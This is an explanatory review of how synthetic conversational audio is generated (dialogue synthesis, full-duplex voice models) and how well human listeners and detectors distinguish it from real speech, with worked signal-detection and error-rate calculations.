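# How well humans and detectors distinguish synthetic conversational audio from real speech

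## What synthetic conversational audio is and how detection is scored

Synthetic conversational audio is machine-made sound that a listener hears as people talking. It can be two or more voices taking turns or one voice answering a caller, with the hesitations, laughter and murmurs such as "mm-hm" that occur in ordinary talk. Engineers have worked on artificial speech for more than fifty years, according to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026). Early systems sounded robotic and monotone. From about 2016, neural networks trained on recordings of human speech produced more natural voices, which are now used by blind readers, film studios and customer service lines, as well as by fraudsters and propagandists. How reliably people or software can tell synthetic audio from a recording of real talk depends a good deal on what a test asks and how the tester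 counts errors.

*Synthetic speech*, the broadest term, is speech whose sound a machine generated or converted, whether or not it imitates a particular person. Siri's and Alexa's replies are examples. Much synthetic speech comes from *text-to-speech* software, which turns written text into spoken audio, as when a screen reader reads a web page to a blind person. *Voice conversion* software starts from a recording. It keeps the speaker's words but replaces the timbre and other identifying features with those of another voice, which is useful in dubbing films.

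A *voice clone* is synthetic speech made to sound like a particular real person, from a sample of that person's voice. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, mention a benign use, which is letting people who have lost the ability to speak talk through a device that sounds like their former voice. Sun and colleagues use "voice cloning" only for systems that take a text and a voice sample, and treat conversion separately. Here, converted speech also counts as a clone if it imitates a real, identifiable person, because how the speech was made matters less to a listener than how it sounds. The press and many researchers call such imitations deepfakes. Other synthetic voices don't imitate a real person, and companies use these generic voices for advertisements and audiobooks.

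*Dialogue synthesis* is text-to-speech that produces two or more speakers in one recording, such as a podcast episode with two hosts generated from a script. A *speech-to-speech system* responds aloud to a person's speech in a live exchange, like Daisy, a voice agent that the telecommunications company O2 released to waste phone scammers' time. Detection differs between the two because a listener can replay a recording and analyze it with software, while someone on a live call has to judge during the call but can ask questions and hear how the system responds.

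### Four questions about one clip

People often confuse four questions about a clip: whether it sounds natural, whether it is synthetic, whether it sounds like a given person, and whether it deceives someone who is not looking for a fake.

Naturalness is a listener's impression, which researchers measure with rating scales that have no correct answer. Whether speech is synthetic or real is a fact, so a listener can get it wrong. For example, a tired clerk reading a script into a cheap microphone may sound less natural than a good text-to-speech voice, but a listener who calls the clerk synthetic has made an error.

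Researchers differ on how far to separate ratings of a voice from judgements of whether it is synthetic. Lavan and colleagues asked listeners "How real does this voice sound?" on a sliding scale, then had them classify each voice as human or AI-generated, and regarded the two measures as largely interchangeable for their purposes. That seems reasonable for a scale labelled "real" when listeners already know that some of the voices are artificial, but it would be less reasonable for other ratings. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, had participants mark the parts of each recording they suspected were synthetic, and separately collected ratings of qualities such as mechanicalness, expressiveness and clarity. A listener could therefore rate a clip as mechanical without marking any of it as synthetic.

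Whether a voice sounds like a particular person is a separate question from whether it is synthetic. A human impressionist may sound like a politician, and a generic assistant voice is synthetic but resembles no one in particular. The listening survey in *Hello, It's Me* (2021) played pairs of speech samples and asked whether the same person had spoken both. A high likeness score therefore does not show whether listeners would have recognised the clip as machine-made if asked.

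Most listening tests warn people that fakes are present, which a fraudster would not do. To avoid giving this warning, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive multiparametric analysis of human deepfake speech recognition*, told participants that they were testing the usability of voice messages. Each participant received five WhatsApp messages from a narrator, each with three statements about a country, and had to reply with the false statement. One of the five messages used a synthetic version of the narrator's voice. In a questionnaire afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, then revealed that one message was fake and asked participants to pick it out. The same people therefore faced the deception question first and the origin question later. The instructions did ask participants to report anything out of the ordinary, so the fake was a little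 less unexpected than it would be in a real attack.

### Scoring a real-or-synthetic judgement

The question of a clip's origin has a right answer, so a tester can score it. Suppose a judge (a listener or a program) hears 100 genuine and 100 synthetic clips one at a time and calls each "real" or "synthetic". Four outcomes are possible. The numbers below are invented.

| | Called synthetic | Called real |
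|---|---|---|
| 100 synthetic clips | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| 100 genuine clips | 40 false alarms | 60 correct rejections |

The hit rate is 90 out of 100, or 90%, and the false alarm rate is 40%. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is (90 + 60) / 200, or 75%.

A more trusting judge might catch only 60 of the synthetic clips and wrongly flag only 10 of the genuine ones, which also gives an accuracy of (60 + 90) / 200, or 75%. On a bank's telephone line, the suspicious judge would turn away four in ten genuine customers and admit one in ten fakes, while the trusting judge would turn away one in ten genuine customers and admit four in ten fakes. The two accuracies match only because the clips are evenly split between genuine and synthetic. With 190 genuine clips and 10 synthetic ones, the suspicious judge would score about 62% and the trusting judge about 89%, and most of the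 clips that either judge flagged would be genuine.

The hit rate alone is no better a summary, since a judge who always answers "synthetic" scores 100%. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on items of only one class and then compute an accuracy score.

Signal detection theory, as Wixted describes it, separates how well a judge can tell two classes apart from how readily the judge gives one of the answers. It assumes that the strength of evidence that a clip is synthetic varies from clip to clip, and that the judge says "synthetic" when the evidence exceeds a personal cut-off, called the criterion. In the simplest version, the evidence follows one normal (bell-shaped) curve for genuine clips and another, equally wide, for synthetic clips. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is called d-prime.

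Nobody can observe the evidence in a listener's head, but the two rates are enough to recover the distance. Let z turn a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z of 50% is 0 and z of 84% is about 1. Put the peak of the genuine curve at 0, the peak of the synthetic curve at d-prime and the criterion at k. The false alarm rate is the part of the genuine curve above k, so z(false alarm rate) = −k. The hit rate is the part of the synthetic curve above k, so z(hit rate) = d-prime − k. Subtracting one from the other removes k:

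d-prime = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

For the suspicious judge this gives 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53. For the trusting judge it gives 0.25 − (−1.28), the same 1.53. The two hear the difference equally well and disagree only about how much evidence an accusation needs. That disagreement is response bias, for which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula

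c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

which is the distance of the criterion from the point midway between the two peaks. The suspicious judge has a c of −0.51 and the trusting judge +0.51. A negative value thus means a leaning towards "synthetic", as long as the tester counts synthetic clips as the signal to be found. Some authors drop the minus sign, and then the meaning flips.

A third judge, with 75 hits and 25 false alarms, also has an accuracy of 75% and no leaning, but a d-prime of only 1.35. This judge is worse than the first two at telling the clips apart, but matches their accuracy because the criterion is better placed. Without their leaning, either of the first two judges would be about 78% accurate.

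These formulas make d-prime independent of the judge's leaning only if the two curves have the same width. Yes-or-no answers cannot show whether the widths match, but graded confidence ratings can. Unequal widths are quite plausible for synthetic speech, because clips from a mix of crude and excellent generators will spread widely. Perfect scores are also a problem, because z of 100% is infinite. A common remedy replaces a rate of 100% with (n − 0.5) / n, where n is the number of clips of that class, and a rate of 0% with 0.5 / n. This makes the highest possible d-prime lower in shorter tests, at about 3.1 with eight clips of each kind compared with about 5.2 with 100.

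Accuracy also depends on how a study scores "unsure" answers. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) let listeners answer "unsure" but counted that as an error. A person who answers "unsure" to a fifth of the clips and flips a coin for the rest would therefore average 40%, so an accuracy below 50% need not mean that anything misled the listener.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates for detectors

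An automatic detector gives each clip a number, its score. In the example that follows, a higher score means a more suspicious clip. The score becomes a verdict only when someone sets a threshold and flags everything above it. The threshold does the work of a listener's criterion, except that an operator can see it and move it. Here is an invented detector with scores from 0 to 100, tried on 100 clips of each kind:

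| Threshold | Synthetic clips flagged | Synthetic clips missed | Genuine clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98 | 2 | 40 |
| 50 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 70 | 70 | 30 | 2 |

As the threshold rises, misses increase and false alarms fall, so at some point the two rates cross. The error rate at the crossing is the *equal error rate*, 10% in this case. Lower is better, and 50% is chance. With a finite number of clips the two rates may never coincide exactly. *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) sets out the usual solution, which is to take the threshold where the gap between them is smallest and average the two:

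equal error rate = (miss rate + false alarm rate) / 2, at that threshold

Equal error rate can also be calculated for listeners. If the assumptions behind d-prime hold, the two error rates are equal midway between the peaks of the two distributions, so a listener with a d-prime of 1.53 has an equal error rate of about 22%.

*AUC* stands for "area under the curve", where the curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. It runs from 0.5 for a detector that does no better than chance to 1 for a perfect one. Pairing each of the 100 synthetic clips with each of the 100 genuine ones makes 10,000 pairs, and AUC is the share of these in which the synthetic clip has the higher score, with ties counting half. Connecting the three points in the table to each other and to the plot's lower-left and upper-right corners with straight lines gives an AUC of about 0.95.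 Straight lines tend to underestimate the area slightly.

Stanislaw and Todorov note that AUC also equals the proportion of correct answers a judge would give when presented with one real and one synthetic clip and asked to choose between them. By their formula, a judge with a d-prime of 1.53 would be right about 86% of the time in this paired test, whereas the two judges with that d-prime scored 75% on single clips. Percentages from the two kinds of test therefore can't be compared directly.

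The same term can have opposite meanings in different papers. In *Audio Deepfake Detection* (2023), a survey, a "false alarm" is a fake that the detector accepts as genuine, the opposite of the sense used above. FAR means the false alarm rate in Wixted's article, but the share of fakes accepted in Zhou and Wang's *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026), where a higher score also means a more genuine clip. These differences don't affect the equal error rate, because the two error rates are the same at that threshold, but they do affect figures at any other threshold.

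Neither the equal error rate nor AUC shows how a detector performs at the threshold a bank or newsroom actually uses. Testers find the threshold where the two error rates are equal separately for each data set, using recordings already known to be real or synthetic. The operator of a working detector doesn't have those answers and must set the threshold before the audio arrives. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for comparing detectors, therefore reports accuracy at a single threshold. AUC covers every threshold, including ones that no operator would choose because they would flag most genuine callers.

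Suppose the operator of the invented detector sets the threshold at 50, and telephone compression then raises every clip's score by 20 points. The order of the clips stays the same, so AUC is still about 0.95 and the equal error rate is still 10%, though the two error rates are now equal at a threshold of 70. At the operator's threshold of 50, the detector now performs as it did at 30 before compression, catching 98 of the synthetic clips and flagging 40 of the 100 genuine callers. Zhou and Wang prove that any transformation that preserves the order of the scores leaves the curve and the equal error rate unchanged, because for every threshold on the new scores there is one on the old scores that flags exactly the same clips. A correction that only rescales the scores may therefore compensate for a badly placed threshold without improving the equal error rate.

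Real changes in the audio are seldom that simple, and they can change how the clips rank as well as shift their scores. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) concludes that the threshold also needs resetting whenever the type of fake changes. Resetting it reliably requires examples of the new audio labeled as real or fake, which an operator may not have.

Alongside the equal error rate, Zhou and Wang recommend reporting the half total error rate, which is the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate at a threshold set on earlier data. On the compressed calls, the detector's miss rate of 2% and false alarm rate of 40% average to 21%, about twice its equal error rate. Zhou and Wang also accept reporting the two rates separately, which is better for most users because a detector with a 40% miss rate and a 2% false alarm rate would also score 21%.

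## How machines produce conversations

The way a synthetic conversation is made partly determines how easy it is to detect. Software can voice a script one turn at a time and join the clips, generate all the speakers in one pass, or speak as one participant in a live conversation. Joining clips can leave audible seams. Generating the speakers together avoids these seams but may give a line to the wrong voice.

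Each method relies on a compact description of sound, because even a modest recording contains 24,000 numbers a second. In the text-to-speech pipeline that Sun and colleagues describe, software converts the text into speech sounds, an acoustic model turns these into an intermediate representation, and another program turns that into a waveform. The intermediate representation can be a mel spectrogram, which charts how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, or a string of codec tokens. A neural codec represents each short frame of audio by the number of an entry in a list, called a codebook, and can rebuild the audio from these numbers. A single entry is too coarse, so a second codebook describes the error left by the first, a third describes the error that remains, and so on.

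*SoundStorm* (Borsos, Sharifi and colleagues, 2023) uses a codec that turns speech into tokens, with 50 frames a second and 12 codebooks of 1,024 entries each. Choosing one entry out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, so a second of speech takes 50 × 12 × 10 = 6,000 bits. Once speech is a string of tokens, developers can generate it with the same kind of model that predicts the next word of a text.

### Voicing a script turn by turn

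The simplest method starts from a script with a speaker's name on each line and a voice for each speaker. Text-to-speech software makes one clip per line, and another program joins the clips with preset silences between them. *SwanVoice* (2026) calls this a common workaround. The method places no limit on the length of the conversation or the number of speakers, and it needs only existing single-voice software.

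When software voices each line without using the audio of the previous one, a reply may not match the tone of the remark it answers. The turn gap, the silence between one speaker's end and the next one's start, also stays the same unless someone varies it. The conversation has no backchannels, the short signals of attention such as "mm-hm" that people make while someone else is talking, unless the maker lays one clip over another.

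Working from text can remove backchannels before any speech is generated. In *Generative Spoken Dialogue Language Modeling*, Nguyen, Kharitonov and colleagues (2022) built a text-based system to compare with their own. They transcribed telephone calls, trained a language model on the transcripts and used text-to-speech software to voice its output. To turn each call into an orderly script, they dropped every turn that fell entirely within another speaker's turn, which is where backchannels usually occur.

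### Generating all the speakers together

In dialogue synthesis proper, one model receives the whole script and produces every voice. Google's SoundStorm, an early example, took a transcript with the speaker changes marked and a short recording of each voice. A first model converted the text into tokens that represent what is said. SoundStorm then filled in the codec tokens, starting with the coarsest codebook and keeping its most confident predictions on each pass. It filled in the 18,000 tokens of a 30-second clip in 27 passes, and the two models together produced a 30-second dialogue in two seconds.

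Google brought synthetic dialogue to a wide public in September 2024 with Audio Overviews, a feature of its research tool NotebookLM. Users upload documents and get a podcast in which two hosts discuss them, without anyone having to write a script. Rettberg (2026), in *AI-generated podcasts*, found that the voices were the same every time and that the hosts constantly talked over each other with "right", "yeah" and "exactly". Their speaking time was almost equal across 20 episodes. In an episode made from a blank page, one host told a story about walking past a friend while looking at a phone. Such signs of a personal relationship are therefore easy to generate, but their regularity might make a series of episodes easier to identify as synthetic than a single one. NotebookLM is a closed product, and published comparisons do not establish whether it generates both hosts in a single pass.

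Dia, an open-source system from Nari Labs, also generates speech for two speakers but handles long scripts badly. Xiao, Xue and colleagues (2025) found in *PodEval* that its speech was often too fast and that it sometimes cut sentences short.

Long conversations are difficult to generate because the model has to keep track of everything it has generated so far, and the computation grows steeply with the number of steps. *VibeVoice Technical Report* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system that needs fewer steps because each one covers more sound. VibeVoice represents speech as 7.5 sets of continuous values a second, rather than as a spectrogram or codec tokens. Ninety minutes of talk therefore takes about 40,500 steps, compared with 270,000 frames for SoundStorm's codec. A language model processes a voice sample for each speaker and a script with speaker labels. At each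 step, a smaller network starts with random noise and removes it in ten stages to produce the next set of values. A decoder then converts the values into a waveform.

VibeVoice does not explicitly generate overlapping speech, so its podcasts should have few or no murmurs from one speaker while the other talks. It also doesn't handle music or background noise. In a test with 24 listeners and eight long scripts, its larger version scored 3.71 out of 5 for realism, against 3.55 for a Google system and 3.34 for one from ElevenLabs. The test included no human recordings, so it doesn't show how close any of the systems comes to real conversation.

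The open-source system MOSS-TTSD uses codec tokens, at 12.5 frames a second with 16 codebooks. In *MOSS-TTSD*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured how often a system speaks a line in the wrong voice. They located each sentence fragment in the audio and checked which speaker's sample it most resembled. In English, about 96% of fragments matched the right speaker for both MOSS-TTSD and the larger VibeVoice. Some of the remaining 4% may be errors by the voice-matching software, but a voice that changes for half a sentence is a flaw that cannot occur when a conversation is made by joining clips.

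### Listening and speaking at once

Older voice assistants wait for silence, transcribe what the person said, compose a reply as text and read it aloud. *From Metrics to Natural Dialogue* (2026) calls this turn-by-turn exchange half-duplex. A full-duplex system keeps receiving the other person's audio while it speaks, so it can stop when interrupted or murmur agreement without taking over. *Voice Agents* (2026) cautions that replying quickly or handling two audio streams at once is not enough to make a system full-duplex, because it must also manage whose turn it is.

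The two-stream design goes back to dGSLM, which Nguyen and colleagues trained without text on 2,000 hours of telephone calls, with each caller on a separate channel. An encoder turned each channel into 50 units a second, chosen from 500 automatically identified sound categories. Two linked copies of one network, one per channel, then continued both streams, each drawing on the other's output, and a vocoder turned the units back into sound. The output had realistic patterns of laughter, overlap, pauses and backchannels, but it scored lower on meaning than the text-based comparison system. A listener could have mistaken it for a real call from its rhythm, but probably not if they followed the words.

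dGSLM generated both callers, whereas Moshi, released in 2024, talks with a person. *NTPP* (2025) expresses the difference in terms of probability. If A and B are the two speakers' token streams, dGSLM models p(A, B), the probability of the whole exchange. Moshi models only its own side, B, given the other:

p(B | A) = the product, over all steps t, of p(bₜ | b₁…bₜ₋₁, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

Each new token thus depends on everything both parties have said so far, including anything the person said while Moshi was talking. *RetroThinker* (2026) describes Moshi as working in 80-millisecond steps and handling three streams: the person's audio, its own audio, and a running text of its own words. At each step, a large network predicts the next piece of text, and a smaller one then predicts eight codec tokens of sound. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), predicting the text first improves the wording,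 which was dGSLM's weakest point.

Researchers have published less about commercial voice modes. In *DUPLEXGEN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wanted to use such products, including OpenAI's gpt-realtime, as a simulated caller, but found that the products stopped talking every time the other party produced a backchannel, whereas most people would continue. Newer versions may no longer do this, and it is not a very dependable way for listeners to detect synthetic speech.

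### Where hesitations, laughter and overlap come from

A script can include disfluencies (breaks in the flow such as "um", repetitions and restarts) and overlapping speech. *TRILOGUE* (2026) produced podcast scripts using a prompt with instructions to add disfluencies and mark occasional overlaps with a written tag. Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite text dialogues in a spoken style, so that a plain statement by the user became "Yeah, I, I use it mostly to, you know". Fillers made up 3.5% of the simulated users' words, close to the 3.9% in Switchboard, a collection of real telephone calls, but repetitions made up only 0.4%, compared with 1.4% in Switchboard. How a written filler sounds depends on the speech synthesiser, and a scripted interruption produces real overlap only if the synthesiser can generate two voices at once.

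The model learns other features from recordings. A breath has no ordinary spelling, so unless the script has a tag for it, the model must learn it from training audio that includes breathing. The same goes for the exact sound of a laugh. Learning when people talk over each other is harder because it works best with a separate channel for each speaker, and most recordings mix everyone together. *Investigating the Effects of Large-Scale Pseudo-Stereo Data and Different Speech Foundation Model* (2024) addressed the shortage of separate-channel recordings by using software to split mixed recordings into one channel per speaker.

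The timing can also come from a separate program, as in *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026), a September paper from Tencent and Wuhan University. Here a language model writes a list of events. Each entry gives the speaker, the words, the type of event (such as a new turn, a backchannel or an interruption) and the earlier event it attaches to, but no clock times. Text-to-speech software voices each event separately, and an alignment program finds where every word begins and ends. The pipeline then places each clip by the rule

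start of clip = start of earlier clip + position of the cue in it + gap + offset

Suppose one speaker's sentence starts 10 seconds into the conversation and the word "Sunday" ends 1.8 seconds into that sentence. An interruption set to follow "Sunday" by 0.12 seconds, with the gap set to 0, starts at 10 + 1.8 + 0 + 0.12 = 11.92 seconds. Shortly after the interrupter's first word, the pipeline fades out the other speaker and cuts the rest of that speaker's sentence. If the script doesn't specify a gap before a reply, the pipeline draws one at random from a distribution based on real conversations. Some values are negative, which makes the speakers overlap.

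The pipeline covers 42 conversational situations in English and Mandarin, from ordinary replies to remarks addressed to a third person. By default, the language model repeated the same patterns and wrote no interruptions in 45 conversations with amused speakers. When the researchers showed it the patterns it had already used and told it to vary them, it wrote 46 interruptions.

DuplexGen, a system by Kim and colleagues, predicts whether a listener should stay silent, give a backchannel or take the turn at places it marks in an utterance, at most eight tokens apart. The researchers asked 248 people in the United States and Britain what an AI assistant should do at such places, revealing the text piece by piece so that they couldn't see what came next. Five people judged each sample. If three chose silence, one a backchannel and one taking the turn, the model learned to predict 60%, 20% and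 20% instead of the majority answer. People wanted more backchannels in cooperative talk such as tutoring, and more turn-taking in competitive talk such as negotiation. They judged from text alone, so the model does not account for the pauses and changes of pitch that also guide real listeners.

Both projects mainly produce training material for live systems. After training on the Tencent conversations, Moshi took 85% of the turns it should have taken, up from 44%. Kim and colleagues trained PersonaPlex, another full-duplex model, on 1,623 hours of DuplexGen dialogue, and listeners' ratings of its turn-taking rose from 3.56 to 3.69 out of 5, a small but statistically significant gain.

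In *Enabling Conversational Behavior Reasoning Capabilities in Full-Duplex Speech*, Pan, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) compared the timing of conversations produced by different methods. They built their own conversations from separately voiced clips and deliberately added overlap. The other timing figures come from an earlier benchmark. A pause here means a silence within one person's turn.

| | Joined clips with added overlap | dGSLM | Moshi | People |
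|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses per minute | 10.7 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| Turn gaps per minute | 7.3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
| Overlaps per minute | 6.7 | 10.9 | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| Share of time in turn gaps | 1.6% | 4.8% | 11.8% | 3.7% |
| Share of time in overlap | 4.2% | 9.7% | 3.1% | 6.7% |

The joined clips overlap about as often as people do, but more briefly, and they contain nearly three times as many pauses as real conversation. Moshi leaves far more silence between turns than people do, while dGSLM produces too much overlap. These are averages, and people vary widely, so long gaps in a single short clip are weak evidence that it is synthetic.

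### Length, voices and response delay in late 2026

Developers' papers report the following limits:

| System | Date | Voices it generates | Longest recording | Response delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeVoice | August 2025 | up to 4 | 90 minutes | not live |
| MOSS-TTSD 1.0 | February 2026 | up to 5 | 60 minutes | not live |
| Moshi | 2024 | 1 | live | 0.2 seconds |
| Qwen3-Omni-D2 | October 2026 | 1 | live | 0.52 seconds |

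The first version of MOSS-TTSD, from June 2025, had a 16-minute limit, which almost quadrupled in eight months. SwanVoice, from May 2026, handles up to four speakers, and its developers say its main remaining weakness is content accuracy.

VibeVoice, MOSS-TTSD and SwanVoice can imitate a voice from a sample without further training. According to its paper, MOSS-TTSD needs only "a short reference audio clip", and Borsos and colleagues already used three-second samples in their 2023 tests. The lack of a long recording is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to cloning a victim's voice, although a clone made from a few seconds of audio may miss habits of speech that a close relative would know.

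Response delays are harder to compare. Moshi's 0.2 seconds is the system's own delay on one particular graphics processor, and its replies in conversation can come later. In the Tencent tests, its median delay before starting a turn rose from 0.08 seconds to 0.56 seconds after the extra training, because it now also attempted harder turns. Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *D2*, converted a turn-by-turn model to full-duplex. The converted model, Qwen3-Omni-D2, took its turn successfully in 99.2% of test cases and handled 99.5% of interruptions. Delays grow when a system has to do something besides talk. *Voice Agents* cites a real-time model that took 6.89 seconds on tasks that required it to use other software. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Long-Session Degradation in Full-Duplex Speech Models* (2026) reports that the growing record of a long call can impair both the sound of the speech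 and the timing of replies.

### Generated podcasts beside human ones

For PodEval, Xiao and colleagues collected human podcasts on 51 topics and compared them with generated ones. In one test, 20 native English speakers rated the naturalness of dialogue excerpts, each roughly 15 to 25 seconds long, on a scale from 0 to 100. Human podcasts scored highest, followed by NotebookLM. MOSS-TTSD and MoonCast, which generate whole dialogues, came next and scored higher than PodAgent, which voices one sentence at a time. PodAgent's lower score is consistent with the weaknesses of joining separate clips, but PodAgent also uses a different voice model.

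The researchers favoured the human recordings by excluding any listener who failed to rank the human podcast in the top two at least half the time. One of the three people they removed was evidently paying attention, having ranked a deliberately robotic voice last in every comparison, but seldom preferred the human excerpt. Listeners also had a human podcast available as an example of natural dialogue.

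In a second test, listeners heard about three minutes of each podcast, taken from its beginning, middle and end, and rated whether it sounded made by humans or AI, from 1 ("definitely AI") to 5 ("definitely humans"), with 3 meaning it could be either. Human podcasts averaged 4.2, NotebookLM 3.3, MOSS-TTSD 3.0 and PodAgent 1.1. The 0.9-point gap between human podcasts and NotebookLM suggests that listeners noticed a difference, although Xiao and colleagues describe NotebookLM as nearly indistinguishable from real podcasts. The voices may not account for the whole gap, since the researchers had favoured podcasts with music and sound effects when choosing the human ones, and the NotebookLM episodes had neither.

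NotebookLM scored slightly higher than the human podcasts for audio quality (4.2 against 3.9) because home recordings have hiss and uneven volume. Clean sound is therefore not evidence that a podcast is genuine. The test predates MOSS-TTSD 1.0, so its scores probably understate what open-source systems could do by late 2026.

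## How well listeners tell single voices apart

In most research on whether people can recognize synthetic speech, listeners hear one voice say a sentence or two and answer "real" or "synthetic", which is a simpler task than judging a podcast. They are usually right 60% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the fakes are good commercial clones and the clips are short and clean, people may do no better than guessing.

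Mai and colleagues (2023) ran one of the larger early tests. According to Sun and colleagues, listeners spotted fakes about 73% of the time, did equally well in English and Mandarin, and benefited only slightly from hearing examples beforehand. Bhatti and colleagues, who later tested voices reading scam scripts, describe Mai's result as approaching chance, which understates how well listeners did. Diel and colleagues (2024) published a meta-analysis of 56 studies with 86,155 participants. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, cite its average accuracy as 55.5% across all media and 62% for audio, the highest for any medium. Those averages mix crude fakes with excellent ones, and all the studies date from 2024 or earlier.

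### Tests with commercial clones

In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) point out that Mai's test had only one speaker per language. They used recordings of 220 Americans and cloned every voice with ElevenLabs, a commercial service that cost as little as $5 a month. Each of 300 listeners judged 40 clips, half real and half cloned, after hearing two examples of each. The clips averaged about five seconds.

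Listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones, which gives a d-prime of about 0.73. One listener in five scored at or below chance on the clones.

Another 304 people, who were not told that some voices might be synthetic, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. The median listener answered "same person" for 100% of the pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of the pairs of a speaker and that speaker's clone, and 11% of the pairs of different people with similar voices. Listeners therefore accepted the clones as the right person more readily than as human, although the two groups had different instructions.

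In the real-or-synthetic test, accuracy was higher for longer clips, and higher for answers to open questions than for sentences read aloud. Open answers tended to be longer, so Barrington and colleagues played 25 more clips to 30 new listeners to separate the two effects. Median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips, 77% for unscripted ones and 83% for clips in which someone read out a question and then answered it. The follow-up was too small to show whether length or spontaneity made the difference. Three quarters of the clips in the main test were single scripted sentences, so a synthetic caller who has to talk freely for a while may be easier to detect than the 60.8% figure suggests.

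Lavan and colleagues found that listeners did much worse with ElevenLabs clones. In October 2024 they played 50 people in Britain 40 human voices and 40 clones of those voices, each saying one sentence from a standard reading passage. The listeners judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human. Their average d-prime was 0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

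Part of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how the researchers prepared the clips. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, hesitations and background noise from both the human and synthetic recordings, and regenerated any clone with an audible fault. They also gave the software about four minutes of each person's speech, while Barrington and colleagues gave it each speaker's answers to two prompts.

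A second group of 50 listeners heard the same human recordings mixed with 40 generic ElevenLabs voices that imitated no specific person. They judged only 41% of the generic voices to be human, and their average d-prime was 1.30. The headline of Queen Mary University of London's press release about the study, *AI voices are now indistinguishable from real human voices*, fits the clones but not the generic voices.

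Lavan and colleagues then played all three kinds of voice to 50 more people, who judged as human 72% of the human voices, 70% of the clones and 39% of the generic voices. For clones, d-prime was 0.13, just large enough to rule out guessing. The paper reports a d-prime of 2.93 for the generic voices, but rates of 72% and 39% give about 0.9, so the 1.30 from the earlier group is a safer figure.

How often listeners judged a real voice to be human depended heavily on which fakes they heard alongside it. The first two groups heard the same human recordings and took the test on the same day. Listeners called 81% of those recordings human when the fakes were generic voices, but only 62% when the fakes were clones.

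### Did listeners become more suspicious between 2021 and 2026?

That effect matters for the largest study, which compares two editions of one online game. *Human Perception of Audio Deepfakes* (Müller, Pizzi and Williams, 2021) reports 14,912 answers from 472 people in the first edition. In each round, a player heard one clip, called it authentic or fake, and then saw the correct answer and a detector's answer. The fakes came from 13 systems in ASVspoof 2019, a public test set for detectors. For the second edition, in 2025 and 2026, Müller and Choong used fakes from 138 systems and collected 35,532 answers from 1,768 people.

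Players caught 72.9% of the fakes in the first edition and 71.2% in the second, which is almost no change. But the share of genuine clips that they wrongly called fake rose from 27.3% to 35.9%. Müller and Choong conclude that people hear the flaws in synthetic speech as well as before and have become more sceptical of all recordings. The two rates for each edition allow a check:

2021: d-prime = z(72.9%) − z(27.3%) = 0.61 − (−0.60) = 1.21

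2026: d-prime = z(71.2%) − z(35.9%) = 0.56 − (−0.36) = 0.92

Players in 2026 were worse at telling real clips from fake ones. They also leaned slightly more towards answering "fake", with the response bias c moving from zero to −0.10.

If listeners had become more suspicious with no change in their ability to tell fake from real, their hits and false alarms would both have risen. At the 2021 d-prime, a listener who flagged 35.9% of genuine clips would also have caught about 80% of the fakes, but the actual figure was nine percentage points lower.

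The players' criterion for answering "fake" fell from 0.60 standard deviations above the peak for genuine clips in 2021 to 0.36 above it in 2026. Players with no leaning keep the criterion midway between the two peaks, so it drops when fakes come to sound more like genuine speech. That accounts for about three fifths of the drop, and the rest is the new leaning towards "fake". These estimates pool people with different leanings and clips of very different difficulty, so their direction is more reliable than their exact values.

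Players may have picked up even the new tendency to answer "fake" during the game, rather than arriving with it. Müller and Choong's accuracy figures imply that about 35% of the clips were genuine, although they state that half were. Overall accuracy was 68.7%, much closer to the 71.2% for fakes than to the 64.1% for genuine clips, whereas an even split would put it midway. Of the 100 sample answers on their data page, *Human Audio Deepfake Perception 2026*, 25 concern genuine clips. Since the game revealed the truth after every round, players could learn that fakes were more common and answer accordingly.

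The sources of the genuine clips also changed, from ASVspoof 2019 alone in 2021 to three other collections in 2026: LJSpeech, which has a single speaker reading from books; ASVspoof 5; and *In-the-Wild*, which takes its genuine recordings from online videos of celebrities and politicians. Listeners could easily mistake compressed or noisy sound from a video for synthetic speech. The public data include the source of each genuine clip, so other researchers can check whether one collection accounted for most of the false alarms.

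Practice may also have contributed. Players got better over roughly their first 20 rounds, and the average player in the analysis completed 32 rounds in 2021 but 20 in 2026. The researchers excluded players with fewer than ten rounds from the 2021 study and those with fewer than five from the 2026 study.

Lavan and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. Their listeners' accuracy on unchanged human recordings differed by 19 points on a single day, depending on which fakes were in the test. The game's 8.6-point fall over about four years is well within that range, and over that time the fakes improved and the genuine clips changed. The public may have become more distrustful, with consequences for courts and newsrooms that Müller and Choong discuss, but this comparison cannot establish that.

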